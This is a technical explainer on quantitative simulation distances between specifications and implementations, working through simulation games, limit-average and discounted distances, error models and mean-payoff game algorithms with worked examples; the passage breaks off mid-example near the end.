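# Quantitative simulation distances between specifications and implementations

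## What it means to measure the distance between a system and its specification

In formal verification, a specification is a mathematical description of a system's allowed behaviour, and an implementation is a model of the system itself. Classical verification gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the implementation satisfies the specification. Quantitative simulation distances and related distances replace that answer with a number. Depending on the distance, the number measures how often the system breaks the specification, how many faults it can tolerate before breaking it, or how far someone can perturb the model before the yes-or-no answer changes.

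*Simulation Distances*, by Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, starts from the idea that correct systems can differ in quality, and so can incorrect ones. Its example is a rule for devices that output an endless string of the letters a and b, which forbids more than two b's in a row. A device that repeats b, b, b, a forever breaks the rule, since one letter in four is a b too many, but a device that outputs only b is plainly worse. A device that outputs only a obeys the rule, and faults could turn two of every three letters into b without producing three b's in a row. A device that uses everything the rule permits, sometimes outputting two b's in a row, also obeys it, but one fault at the wrong moment would produce a third.

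Systems with timing raise the same difficulty. Fahrenberg, Legay and Quaas (2019), in *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games*, consider a railway crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. In one model the gates close 60 seconds ahead, in a second 58 seconds, and in a third only 1 second. A model checker (a program that checks whether a model meets its specification) rejects both the second and third models. A simple distance gives them scores of 2 and 59, so an engineer can see which is dangerous.

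### Transition systems, traces and simulation

A transition system consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of labels, a set of labelled transitions between states, and an initial state. Every state has at least one outgoing transition, so every run is infinite. The sequence of labels along a run is its trace.

The rule about b's becomes a transition system S with three states, 0, 1 and 2, which count the b's since the last a. The label b leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and the label a leads from any state back to 0. State 2 has no transition labelled b, so S does not allow a third b in a row. The device that outputs only a is a single state with a loop labelled a, and the all-b device is a single state with a loop labelled b.

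The most obvious meaning of "the implementation satisfies the specification" is trace inclusion: every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. Simulation asks for more. A specification simulates an implementation if there is a relation H between their states with two properties:

- H contains the pair of initial states.
- Whenever H contains (s, s′) and the implementation has a transition from s to t with some label, the specification has a transition from s′ to some t′ with the same label, and H contains (t, t′).

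Simulation implies trace inclusion, but the converse can fail when the specification fixes a choice before the implementation does. For example, a drinks machine might take a coin and then serve either tea or coffee, as the customer wishes, while in its specification the coin leads either to a state that serves only tea or to a state that serves only coffee. The two systems have the same traces, but no single state of the specification can match the machine after the coin, because the machine can still serve either drink. Simulation therefore rejects some implementations that trace inclusion accepts. Černý and colleagues accept this strictness because simulation takes less computation to check.

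Simulation can also be described as a game, and the distances are based on this game. Player 1 moves in the implementation and Player 2 in the specification. In each round, Player 1 takes a transition, and Player 2 must answer with a transition with the same label. Player 1 wins if Player 2 has no such transition, and Player 2 wins if play continues forever. The specification simulates the implementation exactly when Player 2 has a winning strategy.

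Against the all-b device, Player 2 answers the first b by moving from state 0 to state 1 and the second by moving to state 2. The third b has no answer, and Player 1 wins. Against the device that outputs only a, Player 2 stays in state 0 and answers for ever. (Readers who go to the original should know that the formal section of *Simulation Distances* prints the two players' goals the wrong way round. The companion paper by the same three researchers, *Quantitative Simulation Games*, has them right.)

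### From winning to paying

The Boolean game ends in a loss at the first mismatch, so it does not distinguish a device that errs once from one that errs constantly. To tell them apart, Černý and colleagues let the game continue after a mismatch but penalize it. An error model specifies which extra moves a player may make and the penalty for each.

The general setting is a weighted game graph. This is a transition system in which every state belongs to one of the two players and every transition carries a number, its weight. For a simulation game, a state of the graph records where both systems stand and, after Player 1 has moved, which label still awaits an answer. A strategy is a function from the history of the play so far to the player's next move. A strategy π₁ for Player 1 and a strategy π₂ for Player 2 together fix one infinite play, out(π₁, π₂), and an objective f turns the weights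 along that play into a single number. Player 1 tries to make the number large and Player 2 tries to make it small. The value of the game is

value = sup over π₁ of inf over π₂ of f(out(π₁, π₂)),

where sup and inf are maximum and minimum, extended to infinite sets that may not have one. In words, the value is the highest cost that Player 1 can force however well Player 2 replies. Player 1's choices range over every run of the implementation, so the value describes the worst run and not a typical one. A system that breaks its rule only along some very unlikely path gets the score of that path.

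Two objectives do most of the work. Write v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on for the weights along a play. The limit average is the long-run cost per step:

LimAvg = lim inf, as n grows, of (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁) / n

The lim inf matters only when the running average does not converge, in which case it is the lowest value the average keeps returning to. If the weights are 0, 0, 1 repeated forever, the limit average is 1/3. Adding a hundred 1's at the start leaves it at 1/3, because the effect of any finite prefix on the average shrinks to zero.

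The discounted sum gives early errors more influence:

Disc = (1 − λ) · (v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …), with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 0.9, a single error of weight 1 adds 0.1 to the discounted distance at step 0 and about 0.035 at step 10. The repeating weights 0, 0, 1 give about 0.299, while 1, 0, 0, with the same errors two steps earlier, give about 0.369. The limit average of both sequences is 1/3. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − λ keeps the discounted distance in that range too. Fahrenberg and colleagues leave this factor out, so with λ = 0.9 an error of weight 1 at every step gives a distance of 10 in their version and 1 in the version above. Discounted distances from different papers therefore need rescaling before they are compared.

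The weights are easy to get wrong in a similar way. Each round of a simulation game contains two moves, and Player 1's move has weight 0. Černý and colleagues assign weight 2 to an unmatched answer, so the limit average over all moves equals the share of rounds that contain an error.

A limit-average distance of zero does not guarantee that simulation holds, since an implementation that errs a thousand times and then behaves perfectly forever also has distance zero. The discounted sum does give this guarantee, because every mismatch adds to the distance, however late it comes. For both objectives, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state of the game, which makes the games much easier to solve.

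Fahrenberg and colleagues start from any distance between traces. Each player builds one trace, and Player 1 tries to make the distance between the two as large as possible. The Boolean game is the special case in which the distance is 0 for identical traces and infinite for different ones, so the value of the game is 0 exactly when simulation holds. If the distance instead compares labels by their difference in seconds, the same kind of game can grade the railway crossings.

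### Why the distance has a direction

The distance d(I, S) is the value of the game in which Player 1 moves in the implementation I and Player 2 responds in the specification S, incurring a penalty where necessary. Swapping the two systems gives a different game and usually a different value.

Let I be the device that outputs only a, and let S be the three-state specification. For d(I, S), Player 2 can match every a without penalty, so the distance is 0, which means that the device does nothing the specification forbids. For d(S, I), Player 1 moves in S and can repeat b, b, a forever. Player 2 can only answer with a, and is penalized in two rounds out of every three. No run of S contains a higher share of b's, so under the limit average d(S, I) = 2/3, which measures how much of the permitted behaviour the device leaves out.

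The distance is deliberately asymmetric because a specification usually permits more than any one implementation does, and an implementation should not be penalised for settling choices that the specification left open. Symmetric distances also exist, and they generalise bisimulation, a relation in which each system must be able to match the other at every step. In the game for bisimulation, Player 1 may switch sides before any move. De Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga (2005) showed in *Linear and Branching System Metrics* that trace inclusion and simulation give rise to asymmetric distances, while trace equivalence and bisimulation give rise to symmetric ones.

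The mathematical name for a distance with a direction is a directed metric, or hemimetric. De Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues (2008), in *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics*, define it as a function d with non-negative values that meets two conditions for all x, y and z:

- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

An ordinary metric would also require d(x, y) = d(y, x) and would allow distance 0 only between identical objects. The two remaining conditions, d(x, x) = 0 and the triangle inequality, are the numerical counterparts of reflexivity and transitivity, which make Boolean simulation a preorder (an ordering in which different systems may tie). The triangle inequality is useful because designers often work in stages. If an implementation is within 1/20 of a detailed design, and the design is within 1/10 of the original specification, then the implementation is within 3/20 of the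 specification, and designers can establish this bound without solving a third game.

Černý and colleagues prove both conditions for the distance d used above, under either the limit average or the discounted sum. Their robustness distance, which concerns faults, satisfies the triangle inequality but not the condition d(x, x) = 0. For example, the three-state specification has a robustness distance of 1 from itself.

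The order of the arguments is worth checking in every source. In both 2010 papers by Černý's group, the definition puts the implementation first, but the tables of results list the specification first. The tables give 1/3 for the all-*b* device. Anyone who applies the definition's order to that entry will picture the wrong game, in which Player 1 moves in the specification, outputs *a* forever and forces a value of 1.

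### The questions a distance can answer

A user has to know which question to ask before choosing a distance, because the distances measure different features of a system and a lower distance is not always better.

| Question | Number | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| How badly does the implementation break the rule? | Correctness distance | 0 for a correct implementation; higher is worse |
| How much permitted behaviour is missing? | Coverage distance | The correctness game with the two systems exchanged; higher means more is missing |
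| How many faults can the implementation tolerate? | Robustness distance or masking distance | Lower means more tolerant |
| How large a perturbation is safe? | Stability radius | Higher is safer |
| How close are two specifications? | Quantitative refinement | 0 when one implies the other |

A low correctness distance is not evidence of fault tolerance. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) points out that the correctness and coverage distances describe the nominal system, which does not include faults. The robustness distance is informative only for correct implementations, because Černý's group assign every incorrect one the maximum, 1. The all-b device and the device that repeats b, b, b, a therefore both have a robustness distance of 1, although their correctness distances differ.

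Distances between two specifications matter because large designs pass through several layers of specification before anyone builds an implementation. Fahrenberg (2022), in *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*, argues that a yes-or-no refinement relation between these layers is as fragile as a yes-or-no verdict on a finished system. If a specification gives a mail system four time units to deliver a message and a proposed design needs five, the size of the gap helps an engineer decide whether to repair the design or accept it.

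### Origins

The phrase "model measuring" goes back to *Parametric Temporal Logic for Model Measuring* by Alur, Etessami and colleagues (1999). They added variables to linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating how a system must behave over time, so that a formula can require a response within x steps of a request. Their algorithms find the values of x for which the system satisfies the formula, and the best of those values, such as the smallest bound that holds. The problem is in PSPACE (solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), like ordinary model checking for the logic, but several natural extensions of the language make it undecidable. This work measures a parameter in the specification and does not yet define a distance between two systems.

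Distances came from the study of probabilistic systems, where exact equivalence is especially brittle. A process that takes a branch with probability 0.5 is not equivalent to one that takes it with probability 0.5001, though no user would notice the difference. *Modal Characterisations of Behavioural Pseudometrics* (2015) credits Giacalone and colleagues with first suggesting a metric for such systems. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999), in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems*, took up the complaint that existing equivalences were too sensitive. They and others later replaced the logic behind bisimulation with a real-valued one. Chen, Clerc and Panangaden (2025) describe this as the move from an equivalence to a pseudometric, which is a symmetric distance that may be 0 between different states. More recently, Guthmann, Nora and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Logics For Heterogeneous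 Quantitative Conformances*, compare systems of different types. One of their two main examples is the probability that a Markov chain (a system that moves at random with fixed probabilities) adheres to a specification given as an automaton.

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) borrowed discounting from economics in *Discounting the future in systems theory*. They argued that a possible bug in the distant future of a non-terminating system troubles its builders less than a possible bug today. They also found that, with discounting, small perturbations of a system cause only small changes in its discounted properties, and an algorithm can approximate the distance between two states to any desired precision. In 2008, de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues extended metrics to games in which both players move at once. Their distance between two states is the largest difference in the value of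 any property expressible in a rich logic. If the distance is 0.05, a player's best guaranteed chance of reaching a given goal differs by at most 0.05 between the two states.

In 2010 Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna applied the idea to purely discrete systems, with no probabilities or clocks. A distance could also be defined through trace inclusion, using weighted automata, which assign a number to each trace, but nobody then knew how hard it would be to compute. Simulation games avoided this problem, because the limit-average distances they define can be computed in polynomial time when there are no fairness conditions (requirements that certain states recur forever). *Quantitative Simulation Games* introduced correctness, coverage and robustness under the limit average but left open whether they were directed metrics. *Simulation Distances* settled that question and added the discounted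 sum and fairness conditions.

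## Measuring how badly an implementation breaks a specification

The correctness distance d(I, S) is the value of a simulation game in which Player 2, who moves in the specification, may cheat at a price. To compute it, an engineer writes both systems over one alphabet, adds the cheating moves to the specification, builds the game graph and solves the game. The rule against more than two b's in a row can serve as the example again. Černý and colleagues name its three-state transition system S1 and compare it with several devices, including these four:

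- I1 outputs a forever.
- I2 may output a or b at any time, but never two b's in a row.
- I3 outputs b forever.
- I4 repeats b, b, b, a forever.

I1 and I2 obey the rule, so their correctness distance is 0. I3 and I4 break it.

### Setting up the game

In the game, two labels match only if they are identical, so both systems must use the same name for the same event and take one transition per event. If the implementation has "req" where the specification has "request", every request counts as an error. A label missing from the shared alphabet is worse, because Player 2 cannot answer it even by cheating, and the play enters an error state that it never leaves. Every move there has weight 1, so if Player 1 can force the play into that state, the distance is 1, the maximum.

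The cheating moves come from an error model that Černý and colleagues call output modification. Wherever the specification has a transition from s to s′, they add a transition from s to s′ for every other label in the alphabet. The original transitions have weight 0 and the added ones have weight 2. Player 2 can therefore put any label on a move but must still follow an edge that the specification already has. For S1 the result is:

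| From state | To state | Free label | Label with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | b |
| 0 | 1 | b | a |
| 1 | 0 | a | b |
| 1 | 2 | b | a |
| 2 | 0 | a | b |

The only edge out of state 2 leads to state 0. Player 2 answers a third b by treating it as an a, and the count of b's restarts at zero.

As before, the weight is 2 because only one of the two moves in each round can cost anything.

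The game graph combines the two systems. Player 1 moves from states of the form (s, #, s′), where s is the current state of the implementation, s′ is the current state of the specification, and # means that Player 2 has no label to match. If Player 1 takes a transition from s to t with label σ, the play moves to (t, σ, s′). Player 2 must then take a transition from s′ with label σ, at cost 0 or 2. If that transition leads to t′, the play continues from (t, #, t′). Besides the error state, the graph has at most |S| · |S′| · (|Σ| + 1) states, where |S| and |S′| are the numbers of states in the two systems and |Σ| is the number of labels. With a shared alphabet the error state is unreachable, because every state of the specification has an outgoing edge and every edge now accepts every label.

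### The distances of I3 and I4

I3 has a single state, 0, and Player 1 can only output b. The best play for Player 2 is this:

| Round | State at the start | Label | Player 2's move in S1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, #, 0) | b | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, #, 1) | b | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, #, 2) | b | 2 to 0, cheating | 2 |

After the third round the play is back at (0, #, 0) and repeats. With Player 1's moves included, the weights are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, so the limit average is 2/6 = 1/3. Player 2 has only two other cycles, and both have higher averages. Staying in state 0 requires cheating in every round, which gives an average of 1, and returning to 0 from state 1 requires cheating in every second round, which gives 1/2. The distance d(I3, S1) is therefore 1/3.

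I4 has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and again Player 1 has no choice:

| Round | State at the start | Label | Player 2's move in S1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, #, 0) | b | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, #, 1) | b | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (2, #, 2) | b | 2 to 0, cheating | 2 |
| 4 | (3, #, 0) | a | 0 to 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 2 over eight moves, so the average is 1/4. Player 2 could cheat on the first or second b instead, at the same cost. Avoiding the error altogether is impossible, because S1 has no path with three free b's in a row. Hence d(I4, S1) = 1/4, and the game ranks I4 as the better of the two incorrect devices. (A device that repeats b, b, b, b, a scores only 1/5, a peculiarity of this error model.)

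For devices like these, with only one possible output, the distance is the smallest share of letters that someone would have to change to make the output legal. For I3 this is 1/3, because changing every third b to an a gives b, b, a repeated forever. The distance differs from the share of time for which the device breaks the rule. I3 breaks it at every letter from the third onwards, since each of those letters completes a run of three b's, but correcting one letter in every three is enough to prevent all such runs.

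### Coverage

The coverage distance of I with respect to S is d(S, I). Player 1 now moves in the unmodified specification, and Player 2 moves in the implementation, which has the added cheating transitions. For I1, the coverage distance is 2/3, as found earlier, with Player 1 repeating b, b, a.

I2 does better because it can match an isolated b. It has two states. In state 0 it can output a and stay, or output b and move to state 1, from which only an a leads back to 0. Player 1 again repeats b, b, a. Player 2 matches the first b by moving to state 1, cheats on the second while returning to state 0, and then matches the a. One round in three contains an error, so the distance is 1/3, as Černý and colleagues report.

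Both of their 2010 papers give I4 a coverage distance of 3/4, but under their definition it should be 1. Player 1 obtains 3/4 by outputting a forever, since I4 matches one letter in four. Player 1 can do better by repeating a, a, a, b, which S1 permits. I4 goes through b, b, b, a in step with it and mismatches every letter. The mistake is easy to make because a person working by hand tends to try a constant output first, while the definition takes the worst case over all behaviours.

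Coverage measures how far the most distant missing behaviour lies from anything the implementation can do, not how many behaviours are missing. Suppose a device must output an a first and then behaves exactly like S1. It lacks the infinitely many sequences that start with b, but Player 2 has to cheat only once, so the limit-average coverage distance is 0. Conversely, a single missing sequence can produce a distance of 1 if the implementation has nothing resembling it.

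Černý and colleagues apply coverage to systems that receive inputs, where it measures how much an implementation restricts its environment. In their example, the environment sends requests and cancellations. The system must grant each request in the same step or the next, but must not grant anything in a step with a cancellation, so the environment must not cancel in both steps. They blank out the outputs before playing the game, so that it compares only which inputs the systems accept.

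An implementation that accepts no cancellations scores 1/2, the highest possible score. Player 1 can send a cancellation without a request in every step, so the implementation mismatches every input, and blank outputs fill the other half of the rounds. An implementation that refuses cancellations only in steps that contain a request scores 1/4, because the specification lets Player 1 combine the two in at most every second step. Doubling these scores makes them comparable with those of a system without separate outputs.

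### Computing the value

Each play in the tables above settles into a cycle, and so does optimal play in general. The optimal strategies depend only on the current state, so the play must eventually revisit a state and then repeat itself. The value of the game is the average weight on that cycle.

If the implementation has only one run, Player 1 never makes a choice, and the problem is to find the cycle with the lowest average cost in a graph. Richard Karp published an efficient method for this in 1978. Let n be the number of reachable pairs of implementation and specification states, and let D_k(v) be the smallest number of cheats on any path of exactly k rounds from the start to the pair v. The lowest average is then

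minimum over v of [ maximum over k < n of (D_n(v) − D_k(v)) / (n − k) ],

leaving out any entry for which no path exists. For I3 there are three pairs, one for each state of S1:

| Rounds k | Ending in state 0 | Ending in state 1 | Ending in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no path | no path |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no path |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For state 0, the fractions are (1 − 0)/3, (1 − 1)/2 and (1 − 1)/1, with a maximum of 1/3. The maximum is 1/2 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The smallest of these three maxima is 1/3, which agrees with the direct calculation.

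Once the implementation can branch, both players have choices, and the problem becomes a mean-payoff game, which is a game on a graph with a limit-average objective. The algorithm in Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (1996) first solves a finite version. Let V_k(u) be the total cost of a game that starts in state u and stops after k moves. V₀(u) is 0. For k ≥ 1, V_k(u) is the weight of the next move plus V_{k−1} of the state it leads to, maximized over the available moves if Player 1 moves from u and minimized if Player 2 does. As k grows, V_k(u)/k approaches the value of the infinite game from u.

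For I3, 200 moves make 100 rounds with 33 cheats, an average of 0.33. The exact answer must be the share of errors on some cycle, and no cycle needs more than three rounds, so the only candidates are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and the nearest is 1/3. The same rounding works for any finite game if k is large enough to separate neighbouring candidates.

How large k has to be depends on the largest weight. A weight of a million has only seven digits but can multiply the running time by a million, so computer scientists describe the algorithm as pseudo-polynomial: its time is polynomial in the size of the numbers, though not in their length when written down. This does no harm here, because the weights are always 0 and 2 whatever the systems look like. Černý and colleagues therefore obtain a polynomial bound,

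O( (|S| |S′|)³ · (|E| |S′| + |E′| |S|) ),

where E and E′ are the sets of transitions of the two systems. The bound treats the size of the alphabet as a constant. For I4 and S1 the expression inside the O comes to 12³ · 32, or about 55,000. For two systems with 100 states and 200 transitions each it is 4 × 10¹⁶, so a polynomial bound by itself does not make a large comparison practical.

Later algorithms are faster. *Faster Algorithms for Mean Payoff Games* reduces the problem to energy games, in which a player must keep a running balance from falling below zero. We can test whether a distance is at most ν by adding ν to Player 2's balance each round and subtracting 1 for each cheat. Against I3 with ν = 1/3, the balance after each round is 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and Player 2 can continue forever. With ν = 1/4, each cycle loses 1/4, so any starting credit eventually runs out. Against I4, ν = 1/4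 is enough, but the balance dips to −1/4 after the third round, so Player 2 needs a starting credit of 1/4. The algorithm looks for a sufficient starting credit for every state, and if a state has none, the distance from that state is greater than ν.

Constant weights mattered in 2010 because nobody knew a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with arbitrary weights. The decision problem (whether the value exceeds a given number) was in NP ∩ co-NP, so both yes and no answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. In March 2026, *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) still noted that no deterministic subexponential algorithm was known. That autumn an internal OpenAI model produced a quasipolynomial algorithm, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential; it appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In November, *A Polynomial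 Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm for games with a fixed number of random positions. It uses a polynomial number of arithmetic operations, regardless of the size of the weights. Simulation games have no random positions, so the result covers them. An engineer can now give a cosmetic error a weight of 1 and a dangerous one a weight of a million without losing the polynomial guarantee.

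Discounted distances are also computable in polynomial time if the discount factor λ is fixed, but they again need a correction because each round has two moves. The game graph must discount by √λ per move, so that a whole round discounts by λ. An error in the first round falls on the second move, which is already discounted by √λ, so its weight must be divided by √λ to count in full. In *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games*, Fahrenberg and colleagues multiply by √λ instead, so the value of their game is λ times the distance they define, or 10% too low for λ = 0.9. This does not change rankings under a single λ.

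The players' strategies are worth requesting from a solver along with the value, because Player 1's optimal strategy shows an engineer how to produce the worst run. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that, for arbitrary weights, finding optimal strategies from the values is essentially as hard as solving the game from scratch.

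The strategies also make the result easy to check. If Player 1's strategy is fixed, the lowest-payoff cycle available to Player 2 gives a lower bound on the value. If Player 2's strategy is fixed, the highest-payoff cycle available to Player 1 gives an upper bound. When the two bounds agree, they equal the value. The solver must supply both strategies, because a best reply to an optimal strategy may not be optimal itself, as Dorfman and Zwick show with a small game.

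### Game distance and trace distance

The drinks machine from the comparison of simulation with trace inclusion shows how using the game reduces accuracy. The machine produces only permitted traces, but in its specification the coin leads either to a state for tea or to a state for coffee. Here, both systems return to their initial states after every drink.

In the game, Player 1 inserts the coin and Player 2 must pick one of the two states. Player 1 sees the choice and orders the other drink, which forces Player 2 to cheat. This repeats with every coin, so one round in two contains an error and the correctness distance is 1/2.

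A distance based only on traces would be 0. Fahrenberg, Thrane and Larsen (2011), in *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems*, define such a distance for any way of comparing two traces. If d_T(σ, τ) is the distance between the traces σ and τ, the trace distance between the systems is

d_trace(I, S) = sup over traces σ of I of [ inf over traces τ of S of d_T(σ, τ) ].

This distance is the largest gap, over all traces of the implementation, between a trace and the closest trace of the specification. To match the correctness distance, d_T should be the long-run share of positions at which the two traces differ. When Player 2 cheats by answering a b with an a-edge, the specification's trace has an a where the implementation's has a b, so the cheats occur exactly where the traces differ.

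The trace distance is also the value of a game, one in which Player 1 has to fix the entire run in advance without seeing any of Player 2's answers. Fahrenberg and colleagues use this to prove that

d_trace(I, S) ≤ d(I, S)

for every choice of d_T. The proof is short. Every strategy that ignores the opponent's moves is also available in the ordinary game, and a maximum over more strategies cannot be smaller. The drinks machine has 0 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

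The two distances can differ by the full range of the scale. Suppose the customer orders only once, and the machine then serves that drink forever. Player 2 commits to the wrong drink at the start and has to cheat in every later round, so the game distance is 1 while the trace distance is still 0. Multiplying the trace distance by a constant therefore cannot give the game distance. Fahrenberg and colleagues prove that such pairs of systems exist for every trace distance that depends on anything beyond the first label.

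This can rank a faulty implementation ahead of a correct one. The drinks machine that never breaks the specification has a game distance of 1/2. A machine that repeats coin, tea, coin, coin takes three coins for one cup of tea and breaks the specification at every fourth event, yet its game distance is only 1/4.

The game is still worth using for two reasons. First, its distance is easier to compute than the trace distance, which is what led Černý and colleagues to simulation games. This advantage is greater for real-time systems, where Fahrenberg and colleagues note that trace distances are uncomputable. Second, the game distance never underestimates the trace distance. If the game distance is 0.05, every run of the implementation is within 0.05 of some permitted run. A low score is therefore reliable, but a high score may reflect either real violations or a specification that commits too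 early.

The two distances agree when the implementation has only one run, because information about Player 2's moves then doesn't help Player 1. The values 1/3 for I3 and 1/4 for I4 are therefore trace distances too. An engineer can also make the distances agree by rewriting the specification so that no state has two transitions with the same label. For the drinks machine, this means merging the two states after the coin into one that offers both drinks. The honest machine then scores 0 and the dishonest one still scores 1/4. However, the rewriting can turn n states into as many as 2ⁿ, which may add more work than the game saves.

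Rewriting the specification guarantees a score of 0 for every implementation whose traces are all permitted, but for incorrect implementations it does not always remove the gap between the trace distance and the correctness distance. Suppose a specification allows b forever or c forever, depending on the first letter, and an implementation outputs one a and then either b forever or c forever. No state of the specification has two transitions with the same label. Each trace of the implementation differs from a permitted trace only in its first letter, so the trace distance is 0. But in the game, Player 2 must answer the a by cheating along one of the two edges. Player 1 then chooses the other letter for the rest of the play, so the correctness distance is 1.

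## Choosing what counts as an error and how errors add up

The device I4 repeats b, b, b, a forever, and I5 repeats b, b, b, b, a. The correctness distance from S1 is 1/4 for I4 and 1/5 for I5, so I5 counts as closer to the specification. Černý and colleagues call this result surprising. I5 has longer runs of b, so most people would call it the worse device under a rule against more than two b's in a row. The result follows from the paper's choice of error model, and another reasonable choice reverses the order.

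### Why a longer run can score lower

I4 and I5 each repeat n b's followed by one a, with n = 3 for I4 and n = 4 for I5. In any device of this form, Player 1 never has a choice, so the distance is the smallest share of rounds in which Player 2 must cheat.

A run of n b's contains ⌊n/3⌋ separate groups of three, where ⌊n/3⌋ means n/3 rounded down. S1 has no path with three free b's, so Player 2 must cheat at least once in every group. That many cheats are also enough, because Player 2 can cheat on every third b, return to state 0 each time, and match the remaining letters for free. One cycle lasts n + 1 rounds, so

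d = ⌊n/3⌋ / (n + 1).

| Length of run n | Cheats per cycle | Rounds per cycle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (I4) | 1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 4 (I5) | 1 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

A device with runs of eight b's still scores better than I4, but devices with runs of n ≥ 9 b's do not. As n grows, the distance approaches 1/3, the value for I3, which outputs b forever.

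This happens because, under output modification, a cheat on the third b sends S1 back to state 0 and restarts its count. The fourth b of I5 is then treated as the first b of a new run, so it adds no penalty but makes the cycle longer, which lowers the average.

Discounting does not help. Player 2 now delays each cheat as long as possible, and in both devices the latest possible cheat falls on the third b of a run. Counting from step 0, I4 produces errors at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on, and I5 at steps 2, 7, 12 and so on. The discounted distances are

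I4: (1 − λ)λ² / (1 − λ⁴)  and  I5: (1 − λ)λ² / (1 − λ⁵).

For every λ between 0 and 1, λ⁵ is smaller than λ⁴, so I5 has the lower distance. With λ = 0.9, the distances are about 0.236 for I4 and 0.198 for I5.

This order is right when, for example, a filter has to correct the device's output letter by letter, because I5 needs one correction in every five letters and I4 needs one in every four. But if each extra b does harm, say because b means that a valve stays open, the order is wrong.

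### An error model that keeps counting

Suppose instead that Player 2 may answer any label by staying in the current state of S1, at a cost of 1 per round, and may not cheat in any other way. Within a run, each b either moves S1 one state forward, which can happen only twice, or costs 1. Player 2 therefore pays at least n − 2 per cycle, and pays exactly that by waiting in state 2 until the a arrives. The distance becomes

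d = (n − 2) / (n + 1).

For n = 3 to 9 this gives 1/4, 2/5, 1/2, 4/7, 5/8, 2/3 and 7/10. I4 still scores 1/4, I5 rises to 2/5, and every longer run scores worse than the one before. I3 rises from 1/3 to 1. The new distance is the share of letters at which the device breaks the rule, whereas the old one was the share of letters that someone would have to correct.

A published error model gives the same formula. *Quantitative Specifications for Verification and Synthesis* (Radhakrishna, 2014) defines an error model as a small automaton that reads the two players' labels in each round and outputs a cost. A play in which all labels match must have cost 0. The standard model has a single state and assigns cost 1 to every mismatch, which reproduces output modification. Other models have several states, so the cost of a round can depend on earlier rounds. In the delayed-response model, if the implementation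 doesn't output a grant when the specification requires one, every round has cost 1 until the grant arrives. If the letter a serves as the grant, Player 2 has no cost-0 answer at the third b, and each b from there until the next a has cost 1, which again gives n − 2 per cycle.

Under error models with memory, a single error can also affect the limit average. A single mismatch disappears from the average under the standard model, but under delayed response, a grant that never arrives adds a penalty of 1 in every later round, so the distance is 1. Under Radhakrishna's "no spurious response" model, a grant that the specification did not call for also adds a penalty of 1 in every later round, however well the system behaves afterwards.

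### Setting the prices

*Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications* (Černý, Gopi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the ranking of schedulers depends only on the penalties assigned to errors. Two processes share a resource, and a scheduler can grant it to only one at a time. One specification requires that Process 1 receive a grant in the same step as its request, and the other requires the same for Process 2, so no scheduler can satisfy both when the processes make requests in the same step. The error model adds a penalty of d for each step in which a process waits for an overdue grant and s for each grant that neither process requested. The table lists each scheduler's distance from the first specification and then from the second.

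| Scheduler | d = 2, s = 1 | d = 1, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers Process 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Alternates, even when nobody asks | 1 and 1 | 10 and 10 |
| Alternates only when both ask | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The last scheduler does worst when both processes make a request in every step. Each process then waits in every other step, for an average penalty of d/2. The scheduler that always alternates does worst when neither process makes a request, because every grant then incurs the penalty s. If schedulers are ranked by the larger of their two distances, the alternating scheduler ties for first under the first set of penalties and comes last under the second.

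Error penalties can also express a preference that is awkward to write as a rule. Suppose a system must eventually grant every request, and its designer would prefer it to avoid needless grants. Stating this preference in yes-or-no form takes two more rules: no grant before the first request, and no two grants without a request between them. If the designer later decides that the system should also issue a grant at least every ten steps, both rules need rewriting. Radhakrishna instead adds an ideal specification that never grants anything, with an error model that penalizes each grant. Among the systems that satisfy the original requirement, the designer picks the one closest to this ideal, and the ideal stays the same when the requirement changes.

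Some error models violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the penalty is 1 for replacing red with amber, 1 for amber with green, and 5 for red with green. Three systems that each output one of these colours forever then have distances of 1, 1 and 5, but the triangle inequality requires the third distance to be at most 2. In the 2012 paper, Černý and colleagues prove that the triangle inequality holds exactly when the error model is transitive, meaning that a direct replacement never has a larger penalty in the long run than the same replacement in two stages. A program can check this in polynomial time. It runs three copies of the error model together, adds the penalties for the two stages, subtracts the direct penalty, and looks for a cycle with a negative total.

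This test covers only models that price pairs of labels, so the rule about staying put needs its own argument. It satisfies the triangle inequality because, whenever the middle system stays put, the last one can do so at the same cost. A small change spoils this. Suppose that Player 2 may stay put only when no ordinary answer exists, and compare three systems:

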